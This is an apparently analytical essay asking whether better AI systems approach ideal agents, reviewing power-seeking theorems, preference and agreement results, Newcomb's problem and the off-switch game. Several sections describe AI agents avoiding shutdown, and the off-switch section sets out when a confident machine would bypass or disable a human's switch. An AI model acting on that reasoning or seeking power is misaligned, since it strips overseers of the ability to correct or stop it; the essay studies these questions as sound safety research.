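If AI systems became more like ideal agents as they improved, theories of ideal agents would help predict what future systems will do. Yudkowsky expects something like this, because the odd habits of early chess programs disappeared as the programs got stronger. But a system can resemble the ideal in how well it predicts, how well it chooses, or how consistently it does either, and the evidence suggests that these don't improve at the same rate.

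### Money pumps and Carnot engines

A commenter on the Alignment Forum, gsastry, suggested two arguments that might explain MIRI's interest in ideal agents. One concerns money pumps. Suppose an agent with a banana would pay a penny to swap it for a cherry, another penny to swap the cherry for an apple, and a third to swap the apple for a banana. After three trades it has a banana again and is threepence poorer, and a trader could repeat this until the agent's money ran out. Such preferences make an agent less capable in an obvious sense, so more advanced agents should have fewer of them. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences between gambles contain no cycles like this one, have no gaps, and meet two other conditions, the agent chooses as if it were maximising expected utility.

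On this basis, some people expect training to penalise sure losses and so remove the preferences that cause them. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, assumes that agents maximise expected utility but is sceptical of this reason for the assumption. One difficulty is that training penalises only the losses that occur in training. If nobody ever offers the agent all three trades, its circular preferences cause no loss. The agent could also keep those preferences and avoid the loss by refusing any trade that would take it back to where it started.

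The other argument compares an ideal reasoner to a Carnot engine, an imaginary heat engine with no friction or leaks. Its efficiency is $1-T_c/T_h$, where $T_h$ and $T_c$ are the temperatures of the heat source and the surroundings. With a source at 500 kelvin and surroundings at 300, no engine can turn more than 40% of the heat into work. Real engines get closer to this limit as engineers reduce waste. If there is a similar limit for reasoning, better AI systems should approach it too, whatever their design.

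This argument claims more than Genewein and colleagues' comparison of the theory of AIXI to thermodynamics, since a limit can exist without real systems getting near it. Even for engines, the comparison concerns only efficiency. A diesel engine and a steam turbine can come equally close to their limits while working quite differently inside. The argument is therefore better for predicting what capable systems will achieve than how they will work.

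### Is there an ideal to approach?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agrees that more advanced agents should act more like ideal ones, if such an ideal exists, and should be harder to exploit with money pumps. But he is unsure that it exists, and even if it does, he thinks researchers are unlikely to find it, understand it deeply and use it to improve machine learning before powerful AI arrives by other means. The sooner powerful AI arrives, the less time there is to develop a theory of ideal agents, and the more likely advanced AI is to consist of messy neural networks that the theory doesn't fit.

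Shah also denies that consistent preferences imply goals in the ordinary sense. Take any fixed way of behaving, $\pi$, and define a utility function over complete histories of the world:

$$u(h)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if every action in } h \text{ is what } \pi \text{ would do},\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

An agent that follows $\pi$ always gets the maximum utility of 1. So a robot that only twitches maximises expected utility, and so does the agent that keeps paying to swap fruit. The money-pump argument needs the further premise that the agent cares about fruit and money and not about the trades themselves. Shah accepts that some utility function will probably describe an advanced AI, but he does not accept that the function must be simple or that the AI must calculate expected utilities. He would be very surprised if an AI told to make paperclips acted to maximise the number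 of paperclips at the end of time.

One reply is that AI systems will probably care about results because people train them to bring about particular results. That may well be true, but the argument relies on how the systems are trained, and consistency alone doesn't support the same conclusion.

*Realism about rationality*, a 2018 essay by Richard Ngo, gave the wider disagreement a name. Realists think that a simple and powerful theory describes intelligence in general. Ngo asks whether intelligence is more like momentum, which physicists define exactly and use in simple laws, or more like biological fitness, which is a useful concept but depends on many details of an organism's body and surroundings. Natural selection makes organisms fitter without making them all approach one ideal organism, though some features, such as wings, have evolved several times. If intelligence is like fitness,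 capable AI systems may share a few features but differ in most others, and researchers will learn more by studying trained systems directly than by studying an ideal agent.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

The best test of these views is a set of theorems about power. Steve Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and others had argued that an intelligent agent would seek power whatever its final goal, because power is useful for almost any goal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a version of this claim for optimal policies in environments with finitely many states.

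Their worked example, slightly simplified, is an agent that starts in a hall with three exits and can't return once it leaves.

| Exit | What the agent can do from then on | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Stay off | 1/2 |
| Left | Stay in one room, or alternate between it and a second room | 7/12 |
| Right | Stay in either of two rooms | 2/3 |

POWER is their measure of an agent's ability to achieve a range of goals. For a state $s$ it is

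$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\bigl[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\bigr].$$

Here $R$ is a reward function drawn at random, and $V^*_R$ is the most reward the agent can expect from $s$ onwards. The discount rate $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent is already in $s$ and can't affect that reward. The fraction in front converts the total into an average per step.

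In the table, each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, and distant rewards count almost as much as near ones. If the agent shuts down, it can expect an average reward of 1/2, the average of a single random number. On the right, it can pick the better of two rooms, so it can expect 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. On the left, it can spend at most half its time in the second room, so its average is 7/12, halfway between 1/2 and 2/3.

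Turner and colleagues rearrange the rewards to show which exit an optimal policy takes. If the shutdown state has a reward of 10 and every other state has less, shutting down is optimal. Swapping that reward with the reward of either room on the right makes going right optimal instead. Each reward function that favours shutdown therefore has two rearrangements that favour the right-hand rooms. The argument can start from any reward function, so it doesn't depend on how likely each one is.

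Under the general theorem, agents that maximise their long-run average reward tend to end up wherever the environment offers the larger set of lasting possibilities, and so tend to avoid being switched off. In the video game Pac-Man, running into a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open. Avoiding the ghost is therefore optimal for most reward functions, even though most of them don't resemble the game's real scoring.

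However, the better choice sometimes leads to less power. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives an example where one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 but is optimal with a probability of only 1/3, while another leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3 and is optimal with a probability of 2/3. Keeping more options open can delay an agent that already knows which option it wants.

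The theorem also counts reward functions without accounting for how designers choose them. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good one, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. They proved their results only for optimal policies in finite environments that the agent can fully observe, but expected the main conclusions to generalise.

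### From optimal policies to trained networks

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, dropped the assumption that the agent is optimal. They consider any procedure that takes some settings $\theta$, such as a reward function, and produces a decision. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes $A$ to another set $B$ if rearranging the settings can redirect it from $A$ to $B$. If there are $n$ separate ways to do this for every setting that leads to $A$, then among the rearrangements of any $\theta$,

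$$\#\{\text{settings that favour } B\}\;\ge\; n\cdot\#\{\text{settings that favour } A\}.$$

One example is a Pac-Man game that can end in death, a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes.

| Decision procedure | How often Pac-Man survives | Retargetable from death to fruit? |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the outcome with the highest utility | Under 4 of the 6 assignments | Yes |
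| Pick an outcome at random | 2 times in 3, whatever the utilities | Yes |
| Read a number from 1 to 6, and die only if it is 1 | For 5 of the 6 numbers | Yes |
| Always die | Never | No |

The random player shows that the theorem now has little to do with ideal agents. The player usually survives because two of the three outcomes involve survival, not because survival is useful to it. Relaxing the assumptions makes the theorem cover many more systems, but its conclusion becomes less informative about any one of them. The theorem still doesn't establish that the settings people actually choose are typical.

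Turner and Tadepalli also mention in a footnote that training an AI with rewards doesn't necessarily make it pursue reward, as Turner had argued elsewhere in 2022. In training, rewards determine how an algorithm adjusts the network's weights. The resulting network behaves in ways that earned reward during training, but it won't necessarily try to maximise reward in new situations. Turner later concluded that theorems about optimal policies do little to help predict what trained systems will do.

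This objection would hold even if trained networks were nearly optimal in training. A reward function determines what an optimal policy does, even in situations that never came up in training. A trained network's behaviour in those situations depends on how it generalises, so greater capability doesn't automatically bring it closer to the optimal policy.

In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) try to extend the result to networks like these. They assume that a trained agent has learned some goal, which they represent as a reward function. The agent's behaviour in training must be optimal for this reward function, which may differ from the one its designers used. They then put the agent in an unfamiliar situation where it can shut down or carry on. Let $r_{\text{off}}$ be the reward for shutdown, and $r_k$ the reward for some other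 new state that the agent can keep returning to. Let $V$ be the expected number of visits to that state, with later visits counting for less. If the agent cares enough about the future, $V$ is greater than 1.

1. If shutting down is optimal, then $r_{\text{off}}\ge V r_k$, so $r_{\text{off}}$ is the larger reward.
2. Swap the two rewards. Shutting down is now worth $r_k$, and returning to the other state again and again is worth $V r_{\text{off}}$.
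3. $V r_{\text{off}}$ is greater than $r_k$, so the agent with the swapped goal avoids shutdown.
4. Neither state appeared in training, so the swapped goal fits the training record just as well.

With $n$ such states, at least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals that fit the training record lead the agent to avoid shutdown, so with nine states at least 90% do.

To turn this fraction into a probability, Krakovna and Kramar assume that training picks a goal at random from those that fit. They list this as a simplifying assumption, along with the assumptions that rewards are never negative and that the agent can't get from the new situation to any state it saw in training. The random choice is the weakest of these assumptions. In CoinRun, a video game they discuss, the coin was always at the end of the level in training. When researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and ran to the end. It had learned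 the wrong goal, as the theory allows, but running to the end is a simple extension of what it did before and hardly a random choice. A preference for simple extensions could make an agent more or less likely to avoid shutdown, depending on its training. The theorem still shows that a perfect training record isn't enough to tell whether an agent will avoid shutdown.

Tarsney works in a more general setting, where an agent faces a tree of choices and chance events and can rank the final outcomes in any way. Power is useful for most goals in this setting too, but for many choices we can't tell which option gives more power without knowing something about the agent's goals. The theory predicts more as an agent comes within reach of absolute power, because being able to secure any outcome is at least as good as any other option, whatever the agent wants. An agent with absolute power would be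 omnipotent, so here the prediction becomes more reliable close to the ideal. The prediction still assumes that the agent maximises expected utility.

### What competence alone implies

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) avoids that requirement. It points out that current agents don't satisfy the usual axioms of rationality, and assumes only that an agent is reasonably good at achieving goals. A goal can be a sequence of steps, such as reaching a workshop and then pressing a switch, and its depth $n$ is the number of steps. An agent with a failure rate of $\delta$ achieves every goal of depth up to $n$ with at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible probability. The environment must be finite, fully visible to the agent and governed by fixed probabilities, and the agent must be able to get from any state to any other.

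"General Agents Contain World Models" proves that anyone who can watch a competent agent choose between goals can work out how its environment behaves. Imagine a robot that will try a stiff door ten times. Before it starts, it must commit to one of two goals, either that the door opens at most $r$ times or that it opens more than $r$ times. A competent robot commits to the more likely one. An observer can repeat the offer with different values of $r$, note where the robot switches goals, and use that to estimate the probability that the door opens on any one try.

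If $P$ is the true probability of some change in the environment and $\hat P$ is the estimate recovered from the agent's choices, then

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

When an event has an even chance of happening, the estimate of its probability from an agent with a 10% failure rate on goals of up to 101 steps is wrong by at most about 0.07. The estimate from an agent with a 90% failure rate on goals of up to 1,001 steps has about the same maximum error. An agent therefore needs accurate knowledge to carry out long plans, even if it usually fails. For rare events, the error can be larger than the probability itself. If $P$ is 0.01, the first agent's estimate can be wrong by 0.015. An agent that cares only about what happens immediately after its next action need not have learned any model of this kind.

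The theorem supports a limited form of convergence. To master longer tasks, agents must know their environment better, and in that respect they approach the ideal. In experiments, Richens and colleagues recovered accurate models of the environment even from agents that fell far short of the competence the theorem assumes. However, the theorem takes the agent's goals as given, so it offers no reason to expect power-seeking. It also shows only that the agent's choices contain information about the environment, not that the agent plans by consulting a model.

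### Prediction

Real systems come closest to the ideal in prediction. The ideal there is Solomonoff induction, which no computable predictor can beat by more than a fixed amount. There is also a mathematical reason to expect convergence. When a network learns to predict sequences from many sources, the predictor with the lowest possible average log loss is the Bayesian mixture of those sources, weighted by how often each appears in training. A network that reached this minimum would therefore make Bayesian predictions without being programmed to. If the sources were all the computable ones and shorter programs had larger weights, it would be performing Solomonoff induction.

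Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Learning Universal Predictors* by training networks of several types and sizes on artificial data. One kind of data consisted of bits whose probabilities depended on a varying number of earlier bits. An efficient algorithm can calculate the optimal Bayesian predictions for such data, so the researchers could measure exactly how far each network fell short. Across 6,000 test sequences, larger networks of every type did better. The largest Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, matched the optimal predictor on sequences of 256 bits, the length used in training. On sequences of 1,024 bits, the Transformers failed, while LSTMs, an older type of network, did much better.

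They also trained networks on the output of random programs. Nobody can calculate the ideal predictions for this data, but every network beat a rough benchmark based on the length of the program that generated each sequence. Transformers trained on this data also became slightly better at other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings.

Ebtekar and colleagues point out that the training data can't fully explain such results, so the networks must already favour some functions over others. There is some evidence that they favour simple ones. In one result that Ebtekar and colleagues cite, wide networks with random weights unusually often compute functions that a much narrower network could also compute.

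A system that can represent every program doesn't necessarily predict well. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) gives the example of a machine that copies its input. With the right input it can produce any sequence, but with random input it produces a run of $n$ zeros with a probability of only $2^{-n}$. A machine that always prints zeros produces the same run with certainty. To get close to the ideal, a system must be able to run programs and also weight them appropriately.

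*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) shows how much those preferences matter. Two networks train together, both starting from random weights. One writes small programs, and the other learns to predict their output. The first earns reward for programs that build on what the second has recently been able to learn. This excludes pure noise, which is hard to predict but contains nothing to learn.

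The second network learned from no natural data at all, yet its predictions of real text, images, speech and music improved steadily with more computing power. The loss in each case roughly followed the curve

$$L(C)=E+A\,C^{-\alpha},$$

where $C$ is the computing power used, $E$ is a floor, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the loss falls. The values of $\alpha$ were comparable to those from training directly on natural data. The researchers did use two natural datasets, of text and DNA, to choose settings such as the learning rate, so a little information about the real world leaked in.

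When Cowsik and colleagues instead drew programs at random from a fixed distribution that favours short ones, much as Solomonoff induction does, training progressed far more slowly. The fixed distribution copies the ideal more literally, but it was a worse way to train a good predictor with limited computing power.

Some researchers doubt that we can learn much about ordinary language models from results like these. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) argues that compressing data well is weak evidence that a system approximates Solomonoff induction, because it can do so by learning statistical patterns. The digits of pi, for example, look statistically random, but a short program generates them, so Solomonoff induction would eventually predict them almost perfectly. A better test would hold the statistical patterns fixed and vary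 the underlying programs. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) also questions whether the theory will explain why neural networks generalise so well.

Even a predictor that is extremely close to the ideal on average can be far from it in particular cases. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, show this with a simple construction. Choose an opening sequence to which the ideal predictor gives a probability of $2^{-20}$, about one in a million. Build a second predictor that copies the ideal one, except that after this opening it guesses at random for the next 10,000 bits. Each guess adds at most one bit of loss, so the average extra loss over the whole sequence is at most

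$$10{,}000\times 2^{-20}\approx 0.0095\ \text{bits}.$$

No ordinary benchmark would detect such a small difference. But in an environment that always starts with this opening, the second predictor makes 10,000 worthless predictions in a row.

More generally, let $\eta$ be a predictor's average extra loss. In an environment to which the ideal predictor gives prior weight $w$, the extra error can be as large as a constant times $\eta/w$. Averaged over all environments by their weights, it is only a constant times $\eta$. For cases in between, Li and Teng show that if every kind of task is at most $C$ times as common in use as it was in training, the error is at most of order $\log C+C\eta$. They suggest that this helps explain why models with excellent benchmark scores can do badly on rare tasks, and why extra training data for important but uncommon tasks is worthwhile. The theorem shows that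 such failures are possible, but doesn't measure how often they occur in real models.

### Choice

It is harder to measure how close a system's choices come to the ideal, because someone has to know what the best choice was. Qian, Storkey and He (2026), in *Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, define the loss from an action $a$ in state $s$ as

$$\mathcal{L}(a,s)=Q^*(s,a^\circ)-Q^*(s,a).$$

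Here $Q^*$ is the expected reward from taking an action and then acting optimally in the environment where people use the agent, and $a^\circ$ is the best action. The sum of these losses over a task measures how far the agent is from perfect rationality.

Part of the loss comes from imperfect learning, and part comes from differences between the training environment and the real one. The theory's upper limit on the second part includes a term that grows with the square of the task's length. Researchers tested the theory on two small standard problems, one in which a taxi picks up and delivers passengers on a grid and one in which a walker has to avoid a cliff. As the theory suggested, agents chose better if they had trained in varied environments, and worse if the environment changed after training. The measure works here because researchers can calculate $Q^*$ exactly, which nobody can do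 for a language model that is writing software or running a business.

Another approach is to test whether a system's preferences are consistent, regardless of whether they are good. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika et al., 2025) did this by asking language models which they preferred in pairs of outcomes drawn from a list of 500. It repeated each question several times, with the pair in both orders, then fitted a utility function with random noise to the answers. For larger and more capable models, the fitted function predicted choices better and circular preferences were rarer. In the largest models, the estimated chance of a cycle among three outcomes was below 1%.

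This is the most direct evidence for the money-pump argument's prediction, and it is striking because nobody had trained the models to rank these outcomes. But the method averages many answers before checking for cycles, so a model that always chose whichever option came first would count as indifferent, not inconsistent. The finding therefore applies to a model's average preferences, and its individual answers may vary a good deal. The models were also only stating preferences, not acting on them. Shah's objection still applies, since a system can rank outcomes consistently without pursuing them.

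### Consistency

Hägele and colleagues (2026) looked at this variation in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They asked whether AI systems fail by consistently pursuing the wrong thing or by behaving erratically. To measure this, they ran each model many times on the same task and split its average error into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance},\qquad \text{incoherence}=\frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}.$$

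Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a squared error of 4, all from bias, so its incoherence (the share of error due to variance) is 0. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half has the same average squared error, but all from variance, so its incoherence is 1. The first model's mistakes look like the pursuit of a wrong goal, while the second's look like accidents.

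In every task and model Hägele and colleagues tested, failures became more incoherent the longer the model spent reasoning or acting. Larger models tended to be more coherent than smaller ones on easy tasks, but in several settings they were more incoherent. The researchers also trained networks to imitate an optimiser, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that they learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

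Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when the model's behaviour becomes less erratic. If a larger model cuts the bias term from 6 to 1 and the variance from 4 to 2, its incoherence rises from 40% to 67%, although it is more accurate and steadier. The results are good evidence that capable models' remaining mistakes often differ from those of an ideal agent with the wrong goal, but they don't show that capable models are moving away from the ideal overall.

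Variance also makes a model less reliable than its score on a single try suggests. Suppose a model has a 97% chance of answering each question on a test correctly, and its errors on different tries are independent. It will then answer a given question correctly five times in a row only about 86% of the time ($0.97^5\approx 0.86$).

A second model might always fail on the same 3% of questions and always succeed on the rest. It would also score about 97% on a single try, but its score would stay the same however many times the test was repeated. A test that asks each question once wouldn't distinguish the two models, although they fall short of the ideal in different ways. If the second model fails because it misreads certain pictures, for example, thinking for longer may not help it much.

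## Which conclusions about ideal agents hold for limited ones?

Some conclusions about ideal agents hold for AI systems even if those systems never come close to ideal, but others fail as soon as an agent has any limits. Researchers use idealised agents to show that something is impossible, to specify what a limited agent should aim for, to guarantee safety in the worst case, and to predict behaviour. The condition for a conclusion to hold for limited agents is different for each use.

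| Use | Inference | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Impossibility | If an ideal agent can't do it, neither can a limited one | The ideal agent could do everything the limited one can |
| Specification of a goal | A limited agent should aim for what an ideal one would choose | The recommendation stays the same when the limits return |
| Worst-case guarantee | A safeguard that holds against an unlimited opponent holds against a real one | Only the opponent is unlimited, and real people or machines can run the safeguard |
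| Prediction of behaviour | A real system will act as an ideal one does | The missing limit doesn't cause or prevent the behaviour, and the system is near the ideal in the respects that matter |

An impossibility result for ideal agents also holds for limited ones if removing a limit only adds options, the same condition that problem relaxation relies on. This condition usually holds for a single agent, because the agent can leave spare computing power unused. It can fail when agents respond to one another. For example, unbounded players can't sustain cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma of known length, but Neyman's players with limited memory can.

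### What behaviour can't reveal about preferences

An AI can try to infer what people want from what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether this is possible if the AI doesn't know how rational the people are. They assumed the AI had complete knowledge of a person's surroundings and of the person's policy $\pi$, which is what the person would do in every possible situation.

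They describe the person by a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. The observer looks for a pair that produces the person's behaviour $\pi$, so that $p(R)=\pi$. Their first theorem is that every reward function fits, given a suitable planner, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce $\pi$.

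Suppose someone always chooses tea over coffee. At least three explanations fit.

| Planner | What the person wants |
|---|---|
| Picks the option with the highest reward | Tea |
| Picks the option with the lowest reward | Coffee |
| Picks tea whatever the rewards are | Neither in particular |

All three predict the same choices, so further observation can't decide between them.

An AI in this position can't even limit the harm it might do. Take any reward function $R$ and its opposite, $-R$. Suppose that under $R$ the best policy earns 10, the worst earns −10, and the AI's policy earns 4. If the person wants $R$, the AI falls short of the best by 6. If the person wants $-R$, the best policy earns 10 and the AI's earns −4, so it falls short by 14. The two shortfalls always add up to the gap between best and worst, which is 20 here, so at least one of them must be half the gap or more.

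Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour doesn't help identify its preferences. Each explanation pairs a planner with a reward function, and they measure its simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the pair.

1. Applying a planner to its reward function gives the policy. A program for any fitting pair therefore needs only a short addition to become a program for $\pi$, so no pair can be much simpler than $\pi$ itself.
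2. A few extra lines turn a program for $\pi$ into each of several absurd pairs, such as the planner that ignores rewards. These are therefore about as simple as any pair can be.
3. Reversing both the planner and the reward function also takes only a few lines. The pair that says the person wants the exact opposite, and always fails to get it, is about as simple as the true one.
4. The true pair is probably more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify which choices are mistakes and how large they are.

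The last step is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of human bias would have to include how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The other steps depend on choosing a reasonable programming language, since the true pair could be written as a single symbol in a contrived one. The theory of AIXI has the same difficulty.

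The first theorem also holds for every real system, because a limited observer sees only part of a person's behaviour, and any pair that fits all of it also fits that part. More data and faster computers won't remove the ambiguity. The argument about simplicity applies only to learners that choose between explanations by how simple they are.

Both results leave open the possibility that AI systems can learn what people want. People judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some "normative assumptions" that they didn't get from observation alone. Designers could give an AI similar assumptions, for instance that people usually mean it when they call one of their own choices a mistake. The theorem rules out learning preferences from behaviour alone, for both ideal and limited observers.

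### How much communication agreement requires

In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that two rational people who start from the same prior can't "agree to disagree". If their estimates are common knowledge, meaning that both know them, both know that both know them, and so on, the estimates must be equal. They could reach agreement by telling each other everything they know, but as *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) points out, that might take far too long. Aaronson showed in *The Complexity of Agreement* that they can bring their estimates of a number between 0 and 1 within $\varepsilon$ of each other, with high probability, by exchanging only on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ bits, however much each of them knows.

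In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) applies this theory to people and AI systems that need to agree on how good an outcome is in each of $M$ tasks. Nayebi drops the assumption of a shared prior and asks how much communication even fully rational agents with unlimited computing power would need.

The lower bound comes from an example in which each agent holds a private number for each task, and the quantity they must estimate depends on the sum. An agent that sends $t$ bits can send only $2^t$ different messages, so on average each message narrows its number down to no less than $1/2^t$ of the range. The other agent therefore needs roughly $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits to estimate the quantity to within about $\varepsilon$, or about ten bits for an accuracy of one part in a thousand. The numbers for different tasks are unrelated, so $M$ tasks take about $M$ times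 as many bits.

This impossibility result also holds for limited agents that use their evidence properly, because unlimited agents could hold any conversation that limited ones could. It doesn't cover agents that ignore their evidence. For example, two machines that always answered "one half" would reach a worthless agreement without exchanging any bits.

The bound is also modest unless the number of tasks is enormous. Agreement on a million tasks would take about ten million bits, or little more than a megabyte, but agreement on $2^{100}$ unrelated tasks would be infeasible. Real agreement may need fewer bits, because what people want in one task is usually evidence of what they want in others. Nayebi sensibly concludes that people should limit how many tasks they require agreement on.

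Nayebi also sums the bound over every pair of agents and concludes that communication grows with the square of their number, $N$. That seems too high for this example, because the agents could pass a running total along a line and then pass the final sum back, using fewer than $2N$ messages of moderate length.

Nayebi's largest figures are upper bounds on the time one method takes to reach agreement. With this method, unlimited agents reach agreement using a number of messages that grows in proportion to the number of states a task can be in. For agents with limited computation, the bound on time grows exponentially with the number of states. In one example, the bound is more than $10^{26,000,000,000}$ steps, even though there are only two agents, they share a prior, and their standard of agreement is loose.

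That number is an upper bound for one demanding method, which makes limited agents talk almost exactly like perfect Bayesians. It is large even though the task in the example has only one possible state, which leaves the agents nothing to disagree about. Nayebi leaves open whether better methods exist. A lower bound for ideal agents also applies to limited ones, but a large upper bound doesn't show that any agent must take that long to agree.

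### Newcomb's problem without a perfect predictor

The idealisation in Newcomb's problem is much more obvious. A person can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box containing \$1,000. A predictor has already put \$1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the person to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the person to take both. In many versions, the predictor is infallible. No such predictor exists, so the puzzle may seem irrelevant to how real agents should choose.

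Evidential decision theory treats the choice as evidence about what is in the closed box. If the predictor is right with probability $p$, the expected payoffs are

$$EU(\text{one box})=1{,}000{,}000\,p,\qquad EU(\text{both})=1{,}000+1{,}000{,}000\,(1-p).$$

Taking one box is better when $2{,}000{,}000\,p>1{,}001{,}000$, or $p>0.5005$, so the predictor needs to be only slightly more accurate than a coin toss.

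According to causal decision theory, the choice can't affect what is already in the box. Let $q$ be the probability that the box is full. Taking one box is then worth $1{,}000{,}000\,q$, and taking both is worth $1{,}000{,}000\,q+1{,}000$. Taking both is better by \$1,000, whatever the predictor's accuracy.

| Predictor's accuracy | Evidential value of one box | Evidential value of both | Causal advantage of both |
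|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | \$500,000 | \$501,000 | \$1,000 |
| 50.05% | \$500,500 | \$500,500 | \$1,000 |
| 60% | \$600,000 | \$401,000 | \$1,000 |
| 100% | \$1,000,000 | \$1,000 | \$1,000 |

The two theories disagree about a predictor that is right 60% of the time, just as they do about a perfect one. Perfect accuracy makes the example more vivid, but the argument doesn't depend on it. Assuming it is what Musgrave calls a negligibility assumption, and anyone can check that the assumption holds by lowering the accuracy step by step.

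The puzzle also assumes that the person is certain how the boxes work, and this idealisation matters more. *Decision theories as heuristics* argues that someone who follows causal decision theory, but doesn't fully understand the predictor, should keep some probability for a causal link between the choice and the contents. Suppose the person assigns probability $c$ to the choice determining whether the box is full. Taking one box then gains $1{,}000{,}000\,c$ on average and gives up \$1,000, so it is better whenever $c$ is more than one in a thousand. A small doubt about the set-up is therefore enough to reverse the causal recommendation, even though a large drop in the predictor's accuracy would not change it.

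The post similarly claims that an evidential reasoner who weighed all the evidence against backward causation might take both boxes after all. This is less convincing, because evidential reasoning needs only a correlation between the choice and the prediction. A predictor could be right 60% of the time by studying people's characters, without any backward causation.

According to the post, people who contrast the two theories in such cases are often comparing rules of thumb for limited agents without noticing. One commenter replied that researchers must first work out what the ideal process is, since otherwise they can't tell what a rule of thumb approximates or how well. The post's author answered that people can compare such rules by their results. This answer is hard to apply to Newcomb's problem, because people who take one box end up richer, but causal theorists deny that this makes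 their choice rational. The two sides would first have to agree on which results count.

### Why a machine that knows everything has no reason to defer

An ideal agent can also be a poor guide to a limited agent's behaviour when the limit it lacks causes that behaviour. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied when a machine has a reason to let a person switch it off. The machine's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it isn't sure what that is. It has a plan worth $U$ to the person. It can carry out the plan at once, bypassing the switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the plan and wait for the person to allow it or press the switch.

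Suppose the plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and that the person knows which and decides correctly.

1. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
2. Switching off is worth 0.
3. If the machine waits, the person allows the plan when it is good and presses the switch when it is bad. That is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The machine therefore gains 4 by waiting instead of taking its next best option. In general, with a person who always decides correctly, the gain is

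$$\Delta=\min\bigl\{\,P(U>0)\,\mathbb{E}[U\mid U>0],\;\;P(U<0)\,\mathbb{E}[-U\mid U<0]\,\bigr\},$$

which here is the smaller of 6 and 4. It is the value of the information in the person's decision. The person's choice must depend on whether the plan is good for this to work. If the switch went off at random, like a lightning strike, waiting would never be better than the best of the other two options.

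An omniscient machine gains nothing by waiting for the person's decision, because it learns nothing new from that decision. If it knows that the plan is worth +10, acting and waiting are both worth 10. If it knows that the plan is worth −10, switching off and waiting are both worth 0. If there is even a slight chance that the person will make a mistake, waiting is worse than choosing the better option immediately.

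The next table adds a person who makes the wrong decision 5% of the time.

| Machine's confidence that the plan is good | Act at once | Wait for a person who never errs | Wait for a person who errs 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |

In this example, a machine that thinks its plan is probably good prefers to wait only while its own chance of being wrong is greater than the person's. At 99% confidence, it would bypass a person who errs one time in twenty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the child an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a version where the machine learns the person's preferences from signals. The machine never disables the switch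 if the person is fully rational, but if the person's rationality is limited, it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about those preferences.

Someone who studied only omniscient agents would miss this reason for deferring, and would probably conclude that designers have to make a machine obey against its interests. A machine with limited knowledge has its own reason to defer, but that reason weakens as it learns more. A design that relies on it may therefore be safe for a limited machine but unsafe for an omniscient one. Some designs that pass the Omni Test, however, are safe only if the machine is omniscient and omnipotent.

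Designers can't fix this by keeping the machine as uncertain as possible. A machine that learned nothing about what people want couldn't pick a useful plan to propose. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the machine was most useful when its uncertainty matched the real evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more plans to choose from. The researchers also assumed that the person's decision was the machine's only source of information about the plan. A machine with other sources might disable the switch, consult those sources, and then decide for itself.

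The model also has to assume that people's decisions roughly reflect what is good for them. The machine couldn't learn this from behaviour alone, as Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows. If it is wrong about how people make mistakes, it may treat a justified press of the switch as an error.

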